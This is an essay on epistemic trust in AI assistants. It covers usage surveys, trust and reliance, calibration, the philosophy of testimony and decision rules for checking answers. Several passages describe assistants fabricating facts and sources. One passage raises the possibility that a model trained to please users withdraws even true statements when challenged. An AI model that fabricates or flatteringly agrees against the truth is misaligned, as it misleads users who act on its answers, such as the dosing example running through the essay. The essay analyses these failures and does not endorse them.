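# When to believe an AI assistant: trust in its factual statements and how well that trust follows accuracy

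## What does it mean to trust an AI assistant's statement?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a conversational program that answers questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system that developers train on a very large body of text until it can continue almost any text plausibly. People ask these programs about medicines, taxes, history and the news, and often act on the answers without checking them, though some are wrong. Researchers who study trust in AI assistants ask when it is reasonable to believe an answer, and whether people believe right answers more readily than wrong ones. They draw on the philosophy of testimony (how one party can come to know something from what another says), older studies of how pilots and factory operators work with automatic machinery, and a growing number of experiments with the assistants themselves.

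Many people already use AI chatbots to find information. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots and that 42% of all adults use them to search for information. When Pew asked in June about eight specific health purposes, 34% of adults said they use chatbots for at least one of them, and 22% for information about treatments (Pew Research Center, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). The February survey had asked only about "medical advice", and 20% said yes. The longer list probably caught uses that people would not call advice. People also come across AI-written answers without looking for them. Eddy's *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (2026) reports that 77% of US adults see such summaries at least sometimes. Worldwide figures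 are less certain. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises an interview in the newsletter Big Technology, gives ChatGPT 1.2 billion weekly users, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that a person with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once.

Suppose a woman with a bad toothache asks an AI assistant how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) an adult can safely take in a day. The assistant replies that she can take up to 4 grams in 24 hours, or eight 500-milligram tablets, with at least four hours between doses, and that people with liver disease should ask a doctor first. This is the standard limit for a healthy adult. The reply is clear and courteous and may include a link or two, but it would have looked just as good if it had said 6 grams, which could damage her liver.

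She does not see where the figure came from. The model generates a reply a small piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that such models store a vast amount of information about the world in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and that questions can draw it out. Sometimes the program runs a web search first, and the model composes its reply from the pages it finds. An error can then come from a poor page or from a reply that misreports the page. Either way, the same process produces the wording, so true and false figures appear in the same fluent style. How often the figure is false depends heavily on the subject and has to be measured.

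She also does not know whether asking the same question tomorrow would produce the same number. And unless she mentions the cold remedy she took at breakfast, which also contains paracetamol, the assistant has no information about it, so its reply can be correct in general and still be wrong for her.

She has to decide whether to take the tablets on the strength of the reply, read the leaflet in the packet, or ring a pharmacist. If she believes the figure because the assistant gave it, she shows epistemic trust, a readiness to believe what a source says because the source says it. If she reads the leaflet and finds 4 grams printed there, her belief now rests on trust in the leaflet and no longer on trust in the assistant. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, start from this dependence on sources. They point out that everyone relies on the word of scientists, journalists and other experts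 because nobody has the time or the means to master every subject, and they ask what would justify relying on AI systems in the same way. Philosophers dispute whether a program can be trusted in the full sense in which a person can, but the ordinary cases can be described without settling that dispute.

### Trust and reliance

In everyday speech, "she trusted the answer" may mean that she felt it was right or that she took the tablets. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in *Human Factors* whose definitions AI researchers still use, separates the two by saying that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both conditions hold in the toothache case, because she does not know the limit and would be harmed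 if the figure were wrong.

Lee and See wrote about autopilots and process control, but their account may also apply to AI assistants. They define automation broadly enough to include technology that selects data and transforms information, and they list information retrieval among its settings. Assistants still differ from these machines in two ways. An assistant's statement has no effect until someone believes it, whereas an autopilot flies the aircraft itself. And while an operator who works beside a machine for months sees many of its failures, a person who asks an assistant about a maximum dose seldom finds out whether the answer was right, since a wrong maximum does no harm to someone who stays well under it.

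Lee and See treat trust as part of a chain, an idea they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the source shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. Trust therefore influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so is more trouble than it is worth. Reliance also depends on workload and on the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand. The woman with the toothache may think the reply is probably right and still ring the pharmacist because her husband insists. Or she may have little faith in chatbots but follow the reply because she is in pain at three in the morning.

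Mayer, Davis and Schoorman instead define trust as an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Lee and See acknowledge this 1995 definition as the most widely accepted at the time, but object that it doesn't separate trust from everything else that affects what people are willing to do. The disagreement is smaller than it looks if the intention results from weighing the attitude against the risk. For example, the same woman, with the same opinion of the assistant, might accept its word for the year of a film but not for her baby's dose.

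A questionnaire that asks people how far they trust an assistant measures an attitude, while an experiment that counts how many of its answers they adopt measures reliance, so a result about one doesn't establish the other. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. Among those who ever do so, 57% say they meet inaccurate information there at least sometimes. Many people therefore use a source they know to be faulty. This may be sensible if they notice the errors and discount them, but the survey can't show whether they do, because people can report only the errors they noticed. Satisfaction ratings don't help much either, because a false answer can feel helpful until someone discovers that it is false. In Pew Research Center's health survey, only 5% of those who use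 chatbots for health called the information unhelpful.

### Grounds for trusting a source

On the usual account, which Lee and See take from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, a source's trustworthiness depends on its competence, integrity and goodwill. Competence (they call it "ability") is having the skills the matter requires. Integrity is keeping to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable, such as reporting only what one has grounds for. Goodwill, or benevolence, is having aims that agree with that person's aims. For example, a doctor who knows the right dose but owns shares in the drug company is competent, but a patient may still question the doctor's goodwill.

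For machines, Lee and See translate these into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether that suits the task. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people use it as intended. For an assistant, performance would be its record on questions about doses, and process would include whether it searched for a current page or generated the figure from its parameters. Purpose would include the developer's aims. A developer may want accurate answers, but it also wants people to enjoy the conversation and come back, and these aims can conflict.

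The translation leaves something out, because integrity in a person is a matter of character, and a suitable algorithm may not be the same kind of thing. But the translation does draw attention to what a user could in principle find out. Marchal and colleagues similarly ask that AI systems show competence, behave in epistemically virtuous ways and be falsifiable, which means roughly that others can test what they assert and show it to be wrong. They also want the systems to be aligned with human epistemic goals, which partly serves the purpose that goodwill serves between people.

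Lee and See also observe that people infer one ground for trust from another. Someone who has watched a machine perform well infers that its inner workings are sound, and someone who knows what it is for guesses how it will perform. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several grounds and can be volatile when it rests on only one. The user of an assistant knows little about its process and has only a general idea of its purpose, and most of the performance she has seen consists of answers she never checked. She can directly judge only the quality of the writing, which is weak evidence that the dose is correct.

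### Accepting and rejecting answers

An answer is right or wrong, and the user accepts it or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **The user rejects it** | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

People have also trusted older machines too much or too little, which Lee and See, following Parasuraman and Riley, call misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake, rejecting automated controllers and losing much of their benefit. Underreliance on an assistant doesn't make the news, but a person who dismisses a correct warning about mixing two medicines can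 come to as much harm as one who believes a false reassurance.

The table classifies outcomes, not the quality of the user's judgement. Someone who accepts a wrong answer from a source that is nearly always right has overrelied in this sense, but may have been reasonable to do so. Someone who rejects every answer correctly rejects all the wrong ones without using any judgement. A study therefore needs to report how often people followed good advice as well as how often they followed bad advice.

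The table also leaves out some of the ways people respond to a statement. Lee and See admit that reliance is often a matter of degree and that treating it as on or off is a simplification. The woman might take two tablets now and look up the daily limit later. She might also suspend judgement, which is neither acceptance nor rejection, or check the leaflet before deciding. The table fits most experiments better than it fits her situation because they force a choice.

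### Calibration and discrimination

A person's confidence in an assistant's answers can go wrong in calibration or in discrimination, which are easily confused. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, and Ruth believes every answer with 90% confidence. Her calibration is perfect, because 90% of what she believes at that level is true. But her discrimination is zero, because she is as confident in the 10 wrong answers as in the 90 right ones. If she has time to check 20 answers, she can only pick them at random and expect to find two errors.

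Omar reads the same answers but trusts some more than others. He is 95% confident in 80 of them, and 76 of those are right. He is only 70% confident in the other 20, and 14 of those are right. His average confidence is 90%, the same as Ruth's, and he is as well calibrated as she is. But when he checks the 20 he trusts less, he finds six of the ten errors.

Ines sorts the answers into the same two groups as Omar, but she distrusts machines, so she gives each answer in the better group a 45% chance of being right and each answer in the worse group 20%. Her discrimination equals Omar's, but her calibration is very poor. If she accepts only answers she thinks are more likely right than wrong, she rejects every answer, including 90 that are right.

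Lee and See draw nearly the same distinction for machines. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. Their word for the other quality is resolution, which is poor when large differences in capability make only small differences in trust. They add specificity, meaning that trust may attach to one function of a system, or to its state at one moment, instead of to the whole system. Someone who believes an assistant about common medicines and doubts it about rare ones has trust with some functional specificity, which helps her discriminate between answers on those two topics but not between a right and a wrong answer about common medicines.

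Ruth could have reached her 90% by reading a single published figure about the assistant, but such a figure would not help her tell which answers are more likely to be wrong, as Omar can. For that she would need something that differs from one answer to the next, such as some knowledge of the subject or a source she can open. A general loss of trust would not help her do this either. If a warning leads Ruth to reject 20 answers but gives her no hint which, she will on average reject 18 right ones and two wrong ones. When Omar rejects the 20 he doubts, he rejects 14 right answers and six wrong ones. That is still a bad trade for a pub quiz, but it may be a good one for drug doses.

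People who readily trust automation are not necessarily worse at spotting its errors. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See call the result unexpected. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do at the time, but say the idea needs further study. The result comes from one condition of one experiment on monitoring machinery, so it is weak evidence about conversations with an AI assistant.

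## Is believing an assistant like believing a person?

The woman with the toothache could instead have rung her sister, who is a nurse, and taken her word that the limit is 4 grams. Most people would think that reasonable, although the sister would offer no more proof than the assistant did. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what justifies believing such testimony. Some of the reasons they give rest on facts about people, such as their sense of shame, and a program may have nothing equivalent.

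### Reasons to believe what people tell us

The Scottish philosopher Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), held that we believe witnesses only because we have observed that things usually turn out as they report. Experience has also taught us that this is because people have fairly good memories, tend to tell the truth, and feel shame when caught in a lie. Hume thought that without these discoveries we would not trust testimony at all. Because our trust comes from experience, it should vary with experience. We should believe witnesses less when they contradict one another, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak hesitantly or too vehemently, and when the event itself is improbable.

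This position is now called reductionism, because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference. In the modern version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a hearer may believe a speaker if and only if she has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, those reasons do not ultimately rest on testimony, and she has no unanswered reason to think it false. Global reductionists want evidence that people in general usually say true things. C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could collect this evidence, because to check what Alice tells me about history or medicine I would mostly have to ask Bill, and to check Bill I would need to ask Carly. Elizabeth Fricker, also a reductionist, thinks testimony in general is too mixed a category to judge as a whole, since the same friends may be excellent sources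 on their own taste in music but poor ones on politics. Local reductionists therefore ask for reasons to believe a particular speaker on a particular subject and occasion.

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid took the opposite view, non-reductionism. He thought that God or nature disposes people to tell the truth and, correspondingly, to believe what others tell them, and that children believe everything they are told until they meet with deceit. Coady and other modern non-reductionists say that a hearer is entitled to believe what she is told unless she has reason to think it false or unlikely. Ordinary cases support this view. A three-year-old learns from her parents although she cannot have checked their record, and a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems entitled to believe the answer.

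The usual objection is that such a right would license gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who finds a notebook dropped by aliens. It is apparently written in English and contains a report that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report or to believe it, and would be irrational to believe it.

The traveller may also have more reasons than she first appears to. Faulkner (2002), in *On the Rationality of Our Response to Testimony*, argued that hearers often have reasons because they bring background beliefs about the kind of testimony, the situation, the speaker's character and the claim itself. For example, a passer-by probably knows the town and gains nothing by sending the traveller the wrong way. On Lackey's own view, the speaker must in fact be reliable, but the hearer needs only enough reason to make believing not irrational.

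### Dependence on experts

When the speaker is an expert, the hearer often could not check the statement even with unlimited time. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) asks how believing it can still be rational. The layperson has no good direct reasons to believe the statement, but she has good reasons to believe that the expert does. Hardwig, who says he could not master freshman calculus, believes relativity physics on this basis. What he knows about physicists shows that they have carried out the long and systematic inquiry needed to produce evidence for relativity, but it is not itself evidence for relativity.

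Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who reads a little about her heart and then overrules her cardiologist replaces a well-grounded belief with a worse one. She can ask other doctors whether the cardiologist is any good, but then she depends on them. She may reasonably refuse to defer if she learns that the cardiologist is biased or lying. Such facts matter more to her than to the cardiologist's colleagues, who can test the arguments themselves.

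Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors. The team measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the community as a whole knows such things.

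The chain is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. An assistant's figure for paracetamol may well come from such people. Researchers studied what the drug does to the liver, others put the limit into guidelines and leaflets, websites copied it, and the developer trained the model on text that included those websites. The last step, from the training text to the assistant's answer, is the doubtful one. A pharmacist repeats the guideline figure because she has read it, and she would probably admit it if she had read nothing about the drug, but a model may generate a figure even when its training text contained no good source. So in Hardwig's terms, the woman needs reason to think that the figure depends on somebody's evidence. A link to the leaflet would let her check the figure against an earlier source in the chain.

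### Does an assistant testify?

Many philosophers would say that the assistant has not told her anything in the full sense. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, finds that philosophers usually restrict testimony to persons because they assume that a testifier intends to pass something on, is answerable for its truth, and is the kind of thing that one can trust. Fricker accordingly classes automated railway station announcements as fake testimony. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that most accounts require an intention to communicate, which is a mental state. Bell explicitly assumes that present AI systems have no mental states, but mentions philosophers who disagree.

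The argument from answerability depends less on what goes on inside the speaker. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) takes it from Butlin and Viebahn, who hold that only something open to sanction can make an assertion. This requires that listeners keep track of its credibility, that it be sensitive to their doing so, and that losing credibility be bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn think a language model could meet the first two conditions but not the third. If the assistant gets the dose wrong, its developer may lose customers or a lawsuit, but the program has nothing at stake, whereas the sister would have to face her family.

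Hume mentioned shame because experience had shown that it helps to keep people honest. If experience showed that testing and retraining keep a program accurate, then by Hume's principles they would be grounds for believing it, whether or not it can feel anything.

Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine cannot be insincere, because a machine whose output departs from its internal state has merely broken down, whereas a person who says what she doesn't believe may be lying. Álvarez and Espinosa use this to argue that we can rely on machines but cannot trust them. Williams's argument fits language models poorly, though, because a model can give a false answer without breaking down. It may be working just as it should when it generates the wrong dose, in the same way as when it generates the right one.

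One response to these arguments is to widen the concept of testimony to include what machines tell us. Freiman describes such a proposal by Green, who points out that a belief from a machine can have the same content as a belief from a person, use the same abilities in the hearer, feel the same to her, and have the same standing as knowledge. Freiman rejects the proposal because it would blur the line between human and non-human agents and credit machines with intentions and responsibility. That may be a good reason to reserve the word "testimony" for people, but it doesn't show that the woman's belief about paracetamol has weaker support.

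Freiman and Miller had earlier suggested the term "quasi-testimony". By their definition, which Álvarez and Espinosa quote, a machine produces quasi-testimony when its designers built it to give output that the audience experiences as sufficiently like testimony. The output must also conform to a norm that derives from the norms of testimony or is similar enough to them. A boarding announcement at an airport is an example. Passengers both predict that it will be accurate and think it ought to be.

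Álvarez and Espinosa deny that the term suits language models. A recorded announcement can almost certainly be traced to people who meant it and are responsible for it, whereas nobody can predict exactly what a model will generate. This difference is real but doesn't settle the matter, because a developer could take responsibility for an assistant's general accuracy without foreseeing each reply, just as the publisher of an encyclopedia is responsible for articles that no single editor has read in full.

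We can also treat the reply as an instrument reading, like the number on a thermometer. Ernest Sosa holds that we need some rational basis for accepting what an instrument indicates, and that this basis grows as we use the instrument and find it right. Freiman objects that such accounts suit dials and warning lights but not an assistant's replies. The fuel in a tank moves the gauge's needle, but no comparable causal chain connects the human liver to the assistant's sentence about it. The accounts also cover the device and the user's eyesight but not the content of what she reads.

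Freiman therefore adds a third category, "technology-based beliefs", for beliefs that come from a non-human source in natural language. The label is accurate, but a user can't tell from it alone when such a belief is justified. Bell makes a similar complaint about attempts, including later work by Freiman, to revise the concepts of epistemology for AI. Bell would keep the concepts as they are and model assistants as if they were human testifiers. This means listing how assistants resemble people and how they differ, and reasoning only from the similarities that matter to the question.

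### What each view asks of the user

If Hume was right, the woman needs evidence that the assistant is reliable about common medicines. She may have compared earlier answers with the leaflets in her cupboard. Leaflets are testimony too, so Coady's problem of circularity arises here, though less seriously, because she has other grounds for trusting them. Published accuracy tests help if she has grounds for trusting the testers. Anyone who treats the reply as an instrument reading would ask her for much the same evidence, so a reductionist hardly needs to decide whether the reply is testimony. Fricker's point about mixed categories also applies to assistants, so a good record on film dates is weak support for an answer about drugs.

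On Lackey's hybrid view, whether the woman's belief is justified depends partly on how accurate the assistant is. If two people had identical experience but only one used an assistant that was accurate about medicines, only that person's belief would be justified, even though neither could tell from her own experience whether her assistant was the accurate one.

Other philosophers think the relationship between speaker and hearer justifies the hearer's belief. On the assurance view, a person who tells you something gives you her word, and her word entitles you to believe it. An assistant that cannot give its word would then offer no such entitlement, however accurate it was. Lackey challenges this view with a case in which your friend tells you that the ice-cream shop is open, and Evelyn, who knows your friend as well as you do, overhears. Nobody has assured Evelyn of anything, yet her reason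 for believing it seems as good as yours. If that is correct, the lack of an assurance need not weaken someone's reason for believing an assistant, although it does leave them without a speaker to hold to account.

Some philosophers also hold that a hearer can learn from a speaker only what the speaker already knows, which would rule out learning from a program that knows nothing. Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a creationist who teaches evolution accurately from textbooks but believes none of it. Her pupils seem to gain knowledge that she lacks, which suggests that a source need not believe what it passes on. But Stella understands the textbooks, so the case leaves open whether people can gain knowledge from an assistant if it doesn't understand what it says.

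Non-reductionism would give the user the most freedom to believe the assistant, since it requires no evidence of the assistant's record, but its reasons for presuming that people tell the truth apply poorly to assistants. Reid based this presumption on people's natural disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe what others say. The user still has the second, since people tend to believe fluent language whatever its source. But the assistant's tendency to tell the truth comes from training rather than nature, and may be strong on one subject and weak on another. The case of young children doesn't support the presumption for assistants either. Children could never begin to learn if they had to check their parents' reliability first, but an adult user already knows how to find things out, for instance by reading a leaflet.

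The traveller's stranger is a closer comparison, but people have a lifetime's experience of strangers. Those who first tried ChatGPT in late 2022 had no experience of it, so their position was more like that of the person who finds the alien notebook. Users now know more about assistants, from their own use and from other people's reports. That knowledge can support belief in some answers, but it is the kind of evidence Hume asked for, so such belief does not rely on the default entitlement.

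If the entitlement extended to assistants, knowing that they sometimes make mistakes would not cancel it. On the usual formulation, hearers lose the entitlement only when they have reason to think the particular statement is false or unlikely to be true. If 90 answers in 100 are right, any one answer is likely to be true, so the rule would permit Ruth's habit of believing every answer equally, including the ten wrong ones.

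Some non-reductionists, such as Goldberg and Henderson, also want the hearer to watch for signs of error, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Hume's list of such signs includes hesitation and excessive vehemence, which are of little use with an assistant that states true and false figures in the same style. This may matter less than it seems. Michaelian and Shieber cite evidence from social psychology that people are poor at recognising false testimony even from one another, though other researchers dispute this. Users can still look for Hume's other warning signs, such as disagreement between sources and claims that are improbable in themselves.

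### Trust that can be betrayed

People say they trust both their friends and their cars. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier complained that the great moral philosophers had left scarcely a sketch of a moral theory of trust, and sought to distinguish trusting others from merely relying on them. Her distinction, which Álvarez and Espinosa quote, is based on goodwill. To trust someone is to accept that she could harm you through ill will or indifference, but not to expect that she will. If she lets you down, she has betrayed you, whereas a car that won't start has only disappointed you.

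Some later philosophers think this makes trust too moral, since we can trust a colleague to do a good job without counting on her virtue. But the distinction has been influential, and *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) starts from it. Pritchard's example of reliance without trust is a slapdash tax adviser whose boss audits all his work. His client knows he is careless but can still rely on her tax return being correct.

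Pritchard then proposes a minimal condition for trusting an informant as a person, which is that she presents what she believes to be true. Stella fails this condition because she does not believe her own lessons. Her pupils should still rely on what she teaches, but one who gave up a creationist upbringing because of it might well feel betrayed on learning of her disbelief. In Pritchard's view, an assistant cannot be trusted in this way at all, because it does not understand the language it produces and so can neither believe nor disbelieve it, which makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. People who trust it as they would a person are showing the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot, which is the tendency to attribute thought to a program because its output seems human.

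The argument's weak point is its premise about understanding. Pritchard acknowledges that some researchers reject it, and if they are right, the argument needs another basis, such as goodwill. Even if the premise holds, it does very little to help the woman judge whether the limit is 4 grams. It matters more for whom she may blame if the figure is wrong. She might sensibly feel betrayed by the company that offered her the program as a source of information, but not by the program itself. Freiman quotes Coeckelbergh's view that direct trust in an artefact is indirect trust in the people behind it.

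### Could it easily have been wrong?

Pritchard also denies that generative AI deserves the trust we place in objects, while granting that its answers are very likely to be accurate. The argument relies on a distinction between reliability and safety. A device is reliable if it usually works, and safe if it could not easily fail. If a parachute opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail at every pull of the cord, Pritchard would call it reliable but unsafe, and nobody should trust it. The same applies to a car that barely starts each morning.

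Pritchard argues that knowledge also requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. If a friend tears up your lottery ticket because the odds against it are enormous, she is almost certainly right that it is a losing ticket, but she doesn't know it, because the balls could easily have fallen differently. If she had read the result in a respected newspaper, she would know, because newspapers take great care over such results and could not easily print the wrong one.

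Pritchard likens believing an assistant to believing something based on the odds. Assistants sometimes fabricate facts and even sources in surprising ways, so one that gave a true answer could easily have given a false one. Someone who believes a true answer only because an assistant gave it therefore doesn't know it. They can still gain knowledge with the assistant's help if they check the answer or have independent support for it.

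The first premise, that trust requires safety, is a philosophical claim that better models would not affect. The parachute example is doubtful support for it, because a parachute that fails once in 100 jumps is unacceptable for its failure rate alone. The lottery ticket example separates safety from reliability more clearly, but it concerns knowledge rather than trust. A woman deciding whether to swallow two tablets may care less about safety in this sense than about how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm an error would do.

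The premise that assistants could easily be wrong is the one that depends on measurement, and it may be out of date. Pritchard bases it on observed failures, citing discussions of hallucination from 2024 and 2025. Pritchard also cites work from 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared, for the claim that a change in an image too small for a person to see can ruin a model's description of it. A lower error rate wouldn't refute the premise by itself, since even a very reliable source can be unsafe. But if fabrication became rare and stayed within a few kinds of question, there would be much less evidence that assistants in general are fragile.

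The reasoning also has a gap, whatever the current rate, because false answers to some questions do not show that the true answers to others were near misses. The flawed parachute nearly fails every time, but an assistant might give 4 grams as the paracetamol limit however and whenever the woman asked, since that limit appears on a great many websites. For a rarely prescribed drug, a small change of wording might produce a different number. Researchers can test this by asking the same question many times in different words. Pritchard's argument is probably sound for some questions and unsound for others, which is less than the paper's title claims. It would also give the woman no reason to doubt the paracetamol answer as much as an answer about a rarely prescribed drug.

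### Indifference to truth

Critics often call the output of language models "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar cares what the truth is because she wants to hide it, while a bullshitter cares only whether her words have the effect she wants. Pritchard thinks that the untrustworthiness of AI explains the comparison, and borrows Fredrikzon's phrase "epistemic indifference" for what hallucinations reveal. In Pritchard's view, the model is neither like an expert who makes a mistake while trying to be accurate nor like a deceiver who believes that what she says is false. When a user points out a false statement, the model usually withdraws it at once, whereas we would expect a deceiver to insist on it.

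This evidence is weaker than it looks, because we would also expect immediate withdrawal from a system whose training favoured agreement with the user. If such a system withdrew true statements as readily as false ones, its behaviour after a challenge would reveal little about how it produced the original answer.

The main reply to the charge is that a source need not aim at truth to be worth believing. People trust thermometers, for example, even though thermometers have no aims. Following the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reliabilist tradition, Marchal and colleagues hold that AI systems can yield justified outputs without understanding or intention, so long as they reliably track the truth. Pritchard accepts that assistants are generally reliable and disputes only whether reliability is enough.

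The thermometer's indifference is harmless because heat moves the mercury, but a language model has no such direct connection to its subject. Its training favours likely text, which is usually true where most writers have the facts right, as they do about paracetamol. Where writers are mostly mistaken, or have written almost nothing, the same training may produce a sentence that is only plausible. Similarly, a car salesman who doesn't care about truth will still state the price correctly, because the buyer will see it on the invoice, but what he says about the previous owner may be no guide to the truth. The charge of bullshit can therefore help a user guess where an assistant's errors are likely to be, but not how many there are.

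## When is it rational to rely on an answer without checking it?

Even someone who knows exactly how often an assistant is wrong must still decide what to do with its next answer. The woman with the toothache can ignore the reply, act on it, or check it first. The best choice depends on how likely the reply is to be right and on what she stands to gain or lose.

### Gains, losses and the cost of checking

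A user who acts on an answer without checking it gains an amount G if it is right and loses an amount L if it is wrong. If she ignores it, she gains and loses nothing. If the answer has probability p of being right, acting on it is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is more than zero when p is greater than L/(G + L). So if she could lose as much as she could gain, the answer only needs to be more likely right than wrong. If she could lose nine times as much, it needs to be more than 90% likely to be right.

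She can usually also check the answer. Suppose a check takes c in time, money or trouble and always shows whether the answer is right. She then loses c every time but acts only on right answers, so checking is worth pG − c on average. This is better than acting without checking when c is less than (1 − p)L, the average loss that the check would prevent, and better than ignoring the answer when c is less than pG.

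Suppose someone with a toothache asks the assistant whether a nearby pharmacy is open, and the answer is 95% likely to be right. Relief is worth 10 points to her, a wasted walk would lose her 10, and ringing the pharmacy first would lose her 2. The expected loss from a wrong answer is only 0.5 (5% of 10), less than the loss from ringing, so she should just go. She then asks whether a certain painkiller is safe with her blood-pressure tablets. The answer is again 95% likely to be right and relief is still worth 10, but a mistake could put her in hospital, a loss of 90. The expected loss from a wrong answer is now 4.5, more than the loss from ringing, so she should ring first.

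| Average value to her | Pharmacy (loss of 10) | Painkiller (loss of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the answer | 0 | 0 |
| Act without checking | 9 | 5 |
| Check first | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Acting on the painkiller answer without checking it is better than ignoring it, because 95% is above the 90% threshold, but checking it first is better still. With a loss of 90, she should ignore answers that are less than 20% likely to be right, check those between 20% and about 98%, and act on the rest without checking. With a loss of 10, she can act without checking on any answer that is more than 80% likely to be right.

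Real checks are imperfect. If the pharmacist catches only 80% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, calling about the painkiller is worth about 6.1 instead of 7.5, which is still better than acting on the answer without checking it. A check is worth more if it also supplies the right answer when the assistant is wrong, as a leaflet would.

The calculation treats each decision as a separate bet and considers only averages. Someone who asks hundreds of small questions will get roughly the average result, but good answers to other questions can't make up for a ruined liver. A cautious person might therefore reasonably want more certainty than the formula requires when an error could cause serious harm. The formula also leaves out that checking an answer teaches her something about how far to believe the assistant next time.

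The p in the formula is the probability that one particular answer is right, which is why discrimination is valuable. Of the 100 answers that Ruth and Omar read, 90 are right. Suppose acting on a right answer gains 10, acting on a wrong one loses 10, and each check subtracts 2. Ruth, who is 90% confident in every answer, should act on all of them, for a total of 800. Omar should act on the 80 answers he gives 95% and check the 20 he gives 70%, for a total of 820. Calibration matters too. Ines sorts the answers as well as Omar does, but she gives even the better group only a 45% chance of being right, so she would never act without checking and could get 700 at most.

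### Surprising claims

The probability that an assistant's answer is right can differ from the assistant's accuracy, because it also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand. Hume recognized this when he advised caution about reports of improbable events. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much this prior plausibility matters.

Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a drug causes some rare side effect. The true answer is yes for only 1% of them, or 100, and the assistant is right 95% of the time, whichever answer is true. It correctly says yes to 95 of those 100 questions, but it also wrongly says yes to 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. So only 95 of its 590 yes answers, about 16%, are right. Its overall accuracy is still 95%, because nearly all its no answers are right.

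An unlikely answer is more believable when the question is open, because the assistant's mistakes are spread over several wrong answers. Suppose a patient asks which drug caused her rash, and the assistant names one that had only a 1% chance of being the cause. Suppose also that when it errs, it is equally likely to give any of ten wrong answers. In 10,000 such cases, that drug is the cause in 100, and the assistant names it in 95 of those. It makes 495 mistakes in the other 9,900 cases, but names that drug in only about 50 of them. The answer is therefore about 66% likely to be right. If acting on a right answer gains 10, acting on a wrong one loses 10, and checking subtracts 2, it is rational to act on an answer that is 95% likely to be right, check one that is 66% likely, and ignore one that is 16% likely.

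These figures depend on assumptions that may fail. The 1% has to come from evidence other than the assistant's own answer. The assistant also has to be as accurate when the truth is surprising as when it is not, but a model that learned from what people usually write may well do worse on surprising truths. Its errors may also cluster. If half of them repeat one popular misconception, and its answer is that misconception, the 66% falls to about 28%.

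A claim can be very improbable beforehand and still be credible. Any winning lottery combination had one chance in millions of coming up, but a misprint would be no more likely to produce that combination than any other, so a newspaper's report of it is about as credible as the newspaper's reports in general. Similarly, if all eleven drugs had been equally likely to cause the rash, the assistant's answer would be 95% likely to be right. A claim is more doubtful when it was much less likely than the alternatives.

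### Which accuracy figure applies?

The 95% must also be estimated, and an overall test score can be misleading for individual questions. Suppose an assistant is right on 99% of the common questions that make up nine tenths of a test, but on only 60% of the rarer ones. Its overall score is 95%, and about four fifths of its errors come from one tenth of the questions. Someone who relies on the overall score will check too little in some cases and too much in others. If a wrong answer would mean a loss of 10, she would act on every answer without checking, although the expected loss on a rare question is 4, twice the loss from checking. If it would mean a loss of 90, she would check every answer, although the expected loss on a common question is only 0.9.

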